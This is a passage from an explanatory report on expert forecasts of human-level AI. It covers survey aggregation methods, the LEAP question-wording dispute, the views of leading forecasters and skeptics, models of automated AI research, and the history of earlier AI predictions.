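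ESPAI's sample grew enough between 2022 and 2023 to cut the width of the band roughly in half even if every opinion had stayed the same. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. He recommends shading the middle half of the curves, because even the middle 70% covers too much of the chart to be informative.

### Turning the answers into one forecast

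An analyst has to make several choices to combine thousands of answers into a single curve. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much each choice matters.

He began with the gamma distribution, a standard smooth curve that the original analysis had fitted to each person's three points. The curve has two adjustable parameters, which are generally too few to match three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

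The fitting method contributed to the problem. It minimized squared differences between probabilities, so a ten-point error near certainty counted no more than a ten-point error in the middle of the scale. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

The next choice, how to combine different people's curves, matters much more. An analyst can pick a year and combine everyone's probabilities for it, or pick a probability and combine everyone's years. Averaging the years does not work, as the last column of the table shows. A few respondents evidently entered enormous numbers, perhaps meaning "never", which raised the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to 784,000 years.

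The original analysis averaged the probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. Adamczewski took the median instead. The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or dates, because if half the respondents give at least even odds by 2070, half of their even-odds dates are 2070 or earlier.

For forecasts of the next 20 years, the choice between mean and median matters little for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but a lot for full automation of labor (FAOL). The mean chance of HLMI in that period is 34.7% and the median is 30%. For FAOL, a minority of respondents who gave high probabilities raised the mean to 12.3%, while the median is 2%. For the distant future, a minority of skeptics pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the forecast look more confident even though both curves summarize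 the same answers.

Finally, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers because he considered the two milestones logically almost the same. He resampled the FAOL answers, which were fewer, to give both sets equal weight. His result differs sharply from the earlier curves, which average probabilities and keep the milestones separate.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
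|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski: both milestones, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The 2110 for even odds of FAOL is from his recalculation of the earlier method. The journal article has 2116.)

His 50% date lies between the other two, as one would expect from a merger, but his 80% date is earlier than both. Merging the milestones could not have caused this alone, because if he had averaged all the probabilities, the merged curve would have reached 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843. The date is earlier because he used the median, which is not affected by how skeptical the most skeptical respondents are. The median is also not affected by how high the most optimistic answers go, which helps to make his forecast cautious about the years before 2046.

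One objection to merging answers to different questions is that the result is nobody's opinion. Adamczewski grants that the individual curves are so far apart partly because of the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that the published curves already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects merging on principle would have to separate those too, which would give four forecasts.

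He has "very high" confidence that showing the spread of answers is an improvement, moderate confidence in merging the milestones, and "very low" confidence in using the median, the change that moves the dates most. He says he chose the median only because it works the same way in both directions. His 20% by 2048 is therefore one reasonable summary of the survey, and it doesn't show that the published 50% by 2047 was a mistake.

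### What to do with extreme answers

Statisticians have proposed other ways to pool probabilities, which differ mainly in how much influence they give to extreme answers. In Adamczewski's example, one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, so the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that expert now considers the event ten times less likely.

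The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). The method multiplies the two experts' odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability:

- For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%.
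- For 0.1% and 10%, the odds are 1/999 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0105, which is a probability of 1.0%.

The pooled estimate falls by more than two thirds, compared with less than a tenth for the arithmetic mean. Which response is better depends on the expert who said 0.1%. If that person knows of an obstacle that the other has missed, the estimate should fall a long way. If the person just likes to sound certain, it should hardly move. (Both methods also leave open whether the two experts might share the same mistake.)

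The simple geometric method doesn't work on ESPAI's data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product zero, whatever the other respondents answered. At least half of the respondents asked about fixed years gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within ten years.

An analyst can avoid this problem by capping extreme answers, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%, but then the result depends largely on the choice of cap. Adamczewski used caps to show how strongly the published method, which averages the probabilities, discounts extreme views. It gives roughly the same curves as the geometric method does when every answer below 10% is raised to 10% and every answer above 90% is lowered to 90%. He finds that much discounting excessive for a survey that specifically asked people when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

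### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced LEAP's first results. The average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant, and the rest to a moderate scenario.

Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%.

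A little algebra shows how much the answers leave open. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would choose "rapid" if it is not. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards panelists for reporting the share they expect on average:

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

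Three panelists with very different beliefs could all answer 23%.

| What the panelist expects of the panel | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges correctly (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0%) | 23% | 23% |
| A fifth judge wrongly either way (*a* = 80%, *b* = 20%) | 5% | 23% |
| Most are slow to call progress rapid (*a* = 50%, *b* = 5%) | 40% | 23% |

Only the first panelist holds the view that the institute originally reported. The real panelists may not have done any such calculation. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question and its scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and that one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, but nobody can tell how many.

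By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The new text says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That wording describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell what each respondent meant by their answer.

The institute asked in this way because anyone can score a forecast of the panel's votes by counting them. Nobody could score a direct forecast of rapid progress if people still disagreed in 2030 about whether it had happened. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the format is useful with stubborn experts, who can predict what their peers will say even if nothing would change their own minds. He added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The critics accepted much of this and proposed asking panelists for both their own probability and a forecast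 that the institute can score.

Bouchard originally complained that none of the scenarios described stagnation, so panelists may have come to regard fairly fast progress as the minimum. Even the slowest scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that a panelist who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

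For software, the slow scenario now looks less ambitious than Bouchard thought. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. That was more than four years before the scenario's date. But this does not settle whether the choice of scenarios influenced the answers. To find out, the institute would have to give another random group a different set. ESPAI's organizers did something similar when they asked some respondents about tasks (HLMI) and others about occupations (FAOL), which showed how much the HLMI date depends on its wording.

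Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their economic survey but describe the answers as each respondent's own probabilities. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. That leaves 38.6% for slow progress, ten points more than its share in LEAP's first results. The two surveys had different respondents and ran at different times, so the wording may explain only part of that gap, or none of it.

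Two of the other 17 questions in LEAP's first report also asked for a percentage of the panel, though the critics found them less confusing. The Richter-scale forecasts for 2040 do not have this problem, because panelists gave probabilities directly. The AGI forecasts from spring 2026 do not have it either, because they are probabilities of a majority vote.

The probability that a panel will declare that an event has happened can still differ from the probability of the event. In the critics' example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it does not. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. A similar gap, in either direction, could affect the 80% chance that LEAP's experts give to AGI before 2100.

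## Who expects rapid change soon, who does not, and why?

Experts give very different odds even when asked the same question, so they must hold different beliefs about AI itself. Among the best-known forecasters, the heads of the leading AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. Some computer scientists expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Others think today's methods will never produce human-level AI, though not all of them expect it to be far off.

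### Human-level AI within ten years

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, has quickly shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he gave three to five years at Stanford in June and two to three years in an October interview. The midpoint of his range moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in ten months. He attached no probability to any of these ranges. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets differ on his earlier figures.

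Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has kept to nearly the same date. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he said AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or by early 2027 to early 2028. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that "powerful AI" was likely if scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power, continued for another year or two. That range, mid-2027 to mid-2028, is about five months later than his earlier one. The new forecast depends on the laws holding, and he didn't say how likely that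 is, only that more than a decade of evidence supports them.

OpenAI's leaders have partly stopped treating AGI as a future event. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI much more concretely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman's goals are also easier to check than Brockman's claim. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail completely.

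The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, explains its forecasts in the most detail. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, after moving his AGI date later during 2025. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

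Even within this group, forecasters disagree. One of the three thought the group's model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

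In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, mainly by extrapolating the falling price of computation. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with his forecast that people will merge with far more intelligent machines by 2045. The 2029 date was once an outlier, but it now falls within Hassabis's range.

### A transformation that takes decades

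Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products, and they argue that different things limit the speed of each step. Before a hospital can use a new diagnostic model, for example, someone has to build it into the hospital's software, check how often it fails, retrain the staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades.

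They also deny that AGI is a useful milestone. In their view, building a system that meets some definition of AGI would not cause sudden change, because its effects would still depend on products and adoption. If they are right, Hassabis could be correct about 2029 and the 2030s could still look fairly ordinary.

This disagreement is mainly over whether a very strong form of AGI is close. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and several people from the AI Futures Project published a joint essay on their shared views. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone builds this strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks.

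Like Narayanan and Kapoor, most of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected substantial progress in AI but only modest economic growth.

### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun argues that people and animals plan their actions using an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that text contains too little information to learn such a model. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is developing these "world models". He therefore has a financial interest in the current approach failing, whereas Amodei and Altman have a financial interest in its success.

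LeCun is a critic of the method Altman promotes, but the two have given similar timelines. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. LeCun replied in October 2024 that he had himself estimated several years, if not a decade, for human-level AI, so they did not really disagree, although he thought it could easily take much longer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models are unreliable outside the range of their training data, and that AI will need to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. When Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus complained that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria in Marcus's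 own definition.

Of the people discussed here, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has the forecast furthest from Kurzweil's. In interviews for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Kurzweil gave 2029 and Brooks gave 2200 as the year when AGI would have at least an even chance of having been achieved. In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because human dexterity depends on touch and nobody has collected touch data on anything like the scale of text. His argument bears on HLMI, which includes physical work, much more than on the kind of AGI that LEAP asks about.

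### What the AAAI survey asked

The figure most often quoted in support of the skeptics comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies. Among those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

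The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline, but the question covered all current approaches and gave no date. LeCun could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected human-level AI by 2034 from a different method. The 76% result is therefore compatible with the forecasts of ESPAI respondents who gave HLMI even odds by 2042.

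Participants could also choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions about embodied AI, and AAAI advises readers to keep this self-selection in mind when interpreting those results. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on about 150 people.

The survey's age is a bigger problem. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models were only beginning to reason at length before answering. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes Brockman in September 2026 citing models that were solving mathematical problems open for a century. This counts against the 76% if "current approaches" included training language models to reason and use tools, because scaling has then already gone further than many respondents probably expected. It doesn't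 if the phrase meant only bigger models trained on more text, since the companies have themselves moved on from that.

The AAAI report identified poor long-term planning, the inability to keep learning after training and the lack of a memory for past events as weaknesses. Hassabis gave much the same list of unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview: continual learning, memory, more reliable reasoning and consistency. He and the skeptics largely agree on what is missing but disagree on whether researchers can supply it in two or three years.

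### Can AI automate AI research?

One reason optimists expect the missing parts soon is that AI may help to invent them. A laboratory can automate its own research without a license, new customers or a change in the law. Progress inside a few companies could therefore speed up enormously while other businesses and consumers are still deciding what to buy.

AI Futures use a simple model to estimate when coding, the first large part of that research, will be automated. Let *u* be the speedup that AI gives software engineers, so that *u* = 2 means they work twice as fast as they would without it. The model assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every *D* months, the wait until the Automated Coder is

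months = *D* × log₂[(*u* at the milestone − 1) / (*u* today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speedup of 20 at the milestone. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028 if counted from summer 2026.

The evidence for today's speedup is poor. METR measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thinks this is too low because programmers who rely heavily on AI were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimates averaged 4 times. The formula's result depends heavily on which figure is used, even with the other two numbers unchanged.

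| Speedup today | Where the figure comes from | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, low end | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR, high end | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | fall 2027 |

The gain in the last row is 75 times the gain in the first, yet the dates differ by only two and a half years. With exponential growth, even a very bad estimate of the starting point shifts the date by just a few doubling times. The doubling time matters more. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's starting point would give early 2030, and if the gain leveled off at five times, the milestone would never come.

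The five-month figure is uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because the first was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average. The newer survey also concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly out of respect for colleagues who sensed that the rate was slower.

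AI Futures also estimated the date from AI company revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. All three methods gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

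Faster coding also doesn't guarantee equally fast research. The median Anthropic employee expects AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. If AI did that share instantly and the other 5% took people as long as before, the whole job would go 20 times faster (1/0.05). If AI did 75%, it would go only 4 times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few percent, which probably contain the hardest work. Experiments also need computing power, which adding researchers, whether human or AI, does not provide.

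AI Futures have partly conceded this point. They changed their model to account for the training runs a laboratory needs before it can benefit from a better algorithm, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model. They have also seen evidence in the other direction. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, the model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments, at least on tasks whose results someone can check.

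### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was very weak evidence that it could practice law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and an answer a computer can mark, but much paid work has neither.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for measurements. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR's newer range is entirely above 1. But people may be no better at judging their own speed, which is a reason to discount the Anthropic survey's figure of 4.

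The AI Futures Project partly accepts the criticism. Its forecasts used to rest on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. The project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up actual engineering work, because nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The optimists' best reply is the amount of real work that AI already does. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models which could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier were now writing most of the code at major AI companies. Customers also pay for this work, and Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures, which expects growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Companies are unlikely to keep multiplying their spending on a product that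 doesn't help them, though impressive test scores might persuade them to waste money on one for a year.

That evidence is strongest for software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and mistakes are usually easy to fix. We can infer less from it about nursing or running a factory.

### How fast do institutions adopt technology?

Hassabis's own drug company shows how long the steps after invention can take. Isomorphic Labs started in 2021 to turn DeepMind's biology research into medicines. In February 2026 it reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. But it had yet to apply for its first human trial, which it planned to do by the end of 2026, 澎湃新闻 reports. New drugs commonly spend most of a decade in trials, so at the usual pace its first medicine would reach pharmacies in the mid-2030s.

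Amodei expects much faster change. In a video for investors in November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* in Financial Express. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) answers the objection about trials by arguing that they are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Trials of much better drugs, he argued, would show a benefit quickly. This is plausible for some diseases, but to test a treatment that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers would still have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who gets ill.

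Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a nation of artificial geniuses. He fears that institutions will still be drafting rules when the technology arrives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions give society time to adjust. Both views could be right, because a laboratory can build a dangerous system without waiting for hospitals and courts to adopt it.

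### Insiders and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic put the same questions to its staff and, through the polling company Morning Consult, to the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered.

| Expectation | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
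| AI able to carry out a scientific study by itself by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
| Share of one's own work AI could do by 2030 (average) | 75% | 28% |
| US economic growth in 2030, implied by the median answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

(The public figure for people's own work covers only those with jobs.)

The groups disagree much more about how fast AI will improve than about what it can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks existing AI can design, run and publish a study as a qualified professional would. If employees were more optimistic simply because they had seen better models, they should also have rated today's AI more highly.

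Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap. Among Americans who had never used AI tools, 28% expected AI to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 56% among people who regularly used them at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. But Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly used AI thought it would be able to do 40% of their work, barely half the staff's estimate.

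Anthropic's employees may have watched progress closely enough to judge its speed better than outsiders can. They also chose to join a company whose founders expected powerful AI soon, and many stand to gain if investors come to share that belief. The survey can't separate these explanations, and 91% agreement inside one company is very weak evidence of agreement among experts.

The growth figures deserve particular caution because researchers at Anthropic calculated them from other answers. Even the public's 5.4% is more than twice what the economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast. Ordinary Americans are unlikely to be that much more optimistic about growth than economists, so the calculation probably leaves out much of what slows an economy down. The staff's 17.1% is over four times the growth that Karger's experts expected even with rapid AI progress.

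Public opinion can also move quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question with 7,613 adults in September, the share saying yes had risen from 39% to 44%, more than sampling error would normally produce. Between the two polls, OpenAI announced the "AGI era" and an Anthropic researcher's resignation made AI risk front-page news.

### What signatories endorsed

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The accompanying text mentions the coming decade only to describe AI companies' stated goals. As with the economists' statement of July 2026,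 people with very different estimates of the odds of rapid change could sign it.

The September 2026 calls for a slowdown are no better as evidence of a shared date. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Four days later, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

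The AI leaders who endorsed Amodei's call for slower development did so in different terms. Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. All of them could support slower development without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, or even on what it is.

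Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were issuing warnings to win public favor and set the terms of their own oversight. Hassabis has said he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. A forecast meant to persuade can still be sincere, but its wording is a poor guide to how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is.

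An agreed slowdown would also push back the forecast dates, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology. Amodei hopes it could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so if the laboratories slow down and the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 instead of 2028, Kokotajlo's forecast will not have been wrong.

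## Have experts always put human-level AI about twenty years away?

Skeptics often respond to these forecasts by saying that experts have been putting human-level AI twenty years away since the 1950s. If so, the dates reflect a habit among experts rather than knowledge about machines. Such a forecast has a receding horizon, meaning its date moves one year later for every year that passes.

### What the pioneers predicted

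Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the most famous early forecast. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes an example from Simon. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions, but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. The company should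 use computers for the investments and leave the grievances to the executives, even though the executives are slower at both.

Simon could therefore expect people to keep plenty of work and still mean what he wrote about capability. In the same essay, he thought it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade", a bold forecast that proved wrong.

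The mathematician I. J. Good published four estimates in eleven years, all for machines that could take over scientific work.

| Year of forecast | Good's estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | more likely than not by the end of the century | up to 35 |
| 1970 | about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

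Between the first and last of these, his central date moved back by fifteen years, so his horizon receded faster than the calendar.

Marvin Minsky of MIT was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected researchers to have largely solved the problem within a generation. People often attribute to him the much more extreme forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. It comes from a 1970 article in *Life* by Brad Darrach, and Minsky denied having said it. The article is unreliable in other ways. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as ready to spend months exploring the moon.

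Some well-informed people had doubts at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. After Minsky made some optimistic bets about computers at a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser considers his arguments largely correct. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

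After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. John McCarthy, who had been as optimistic as anyone, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". People who later searched the literature found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. So there is almost no evidence that experts were saying "twenty years" during these two decades.

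### The 1972 poll

The best evidence on what less famous researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which is an overstatement if the 27% figure is right.

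Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, while most later surveys gave 30 to 40. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If we spread the 50-year answers evenly between 20 and 50, the median falls to about 42 years, which is still about twice the 20 years that experts supposedly always predict.

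Sixty-three people answered this question, while the main collection of published AI predictions had only eleven others from before 1980. The pioneers' forecasts are much better known, but they came from far fewer people and were made earlier. By 1972, researchers had had about fifteen years to see how hard the problem was.

The fifty-year answer meant 2022. If the best systems of early 2026 count as AGI, as claimed in the *Nature* article that Ord cites, that answer was only about four years too early. If the standard is HLMI, which includes physical work, machines have not yet met it. By either standard, the 42% who expected to wait more than fifty years were right.

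### Ninety-five predictions

Much of the evidence for the twenty-year claim comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper starts with a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, assembled by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

To make the predictions comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's date for a group. Some people had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, and he didn't adjust their dates.

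These rules can change a forecast considerably. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method could turn the second forecast into a range starting today, with a midpoint only fifty years away.

In the paper, 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala considered the first figure weak evidence that experts prefer this range. They found the similarity between the groups more worrying, because it suggested that experts were guessing the same way as everyone else. Even on these numbers, though, "always twenty years" is an exaggeration, because about two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range and gaps of fifty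 years between experts were common.

The paper also found a similar pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, however careful it was. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 could not have failed by then. The similarity between old and new predictions shows that people placed human-level AI a similar number of years away, but not that they reasoned equally badly.

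Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just soon enough to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall in a ten-year window, so 22% is no sign of clustering.

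If the law were true, older forecasters would also predict much shorter waits, because they have fewer years left. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero. A few extreme predictions could hide a real relationship, but neither test supports the law.

### The mislabeled experts

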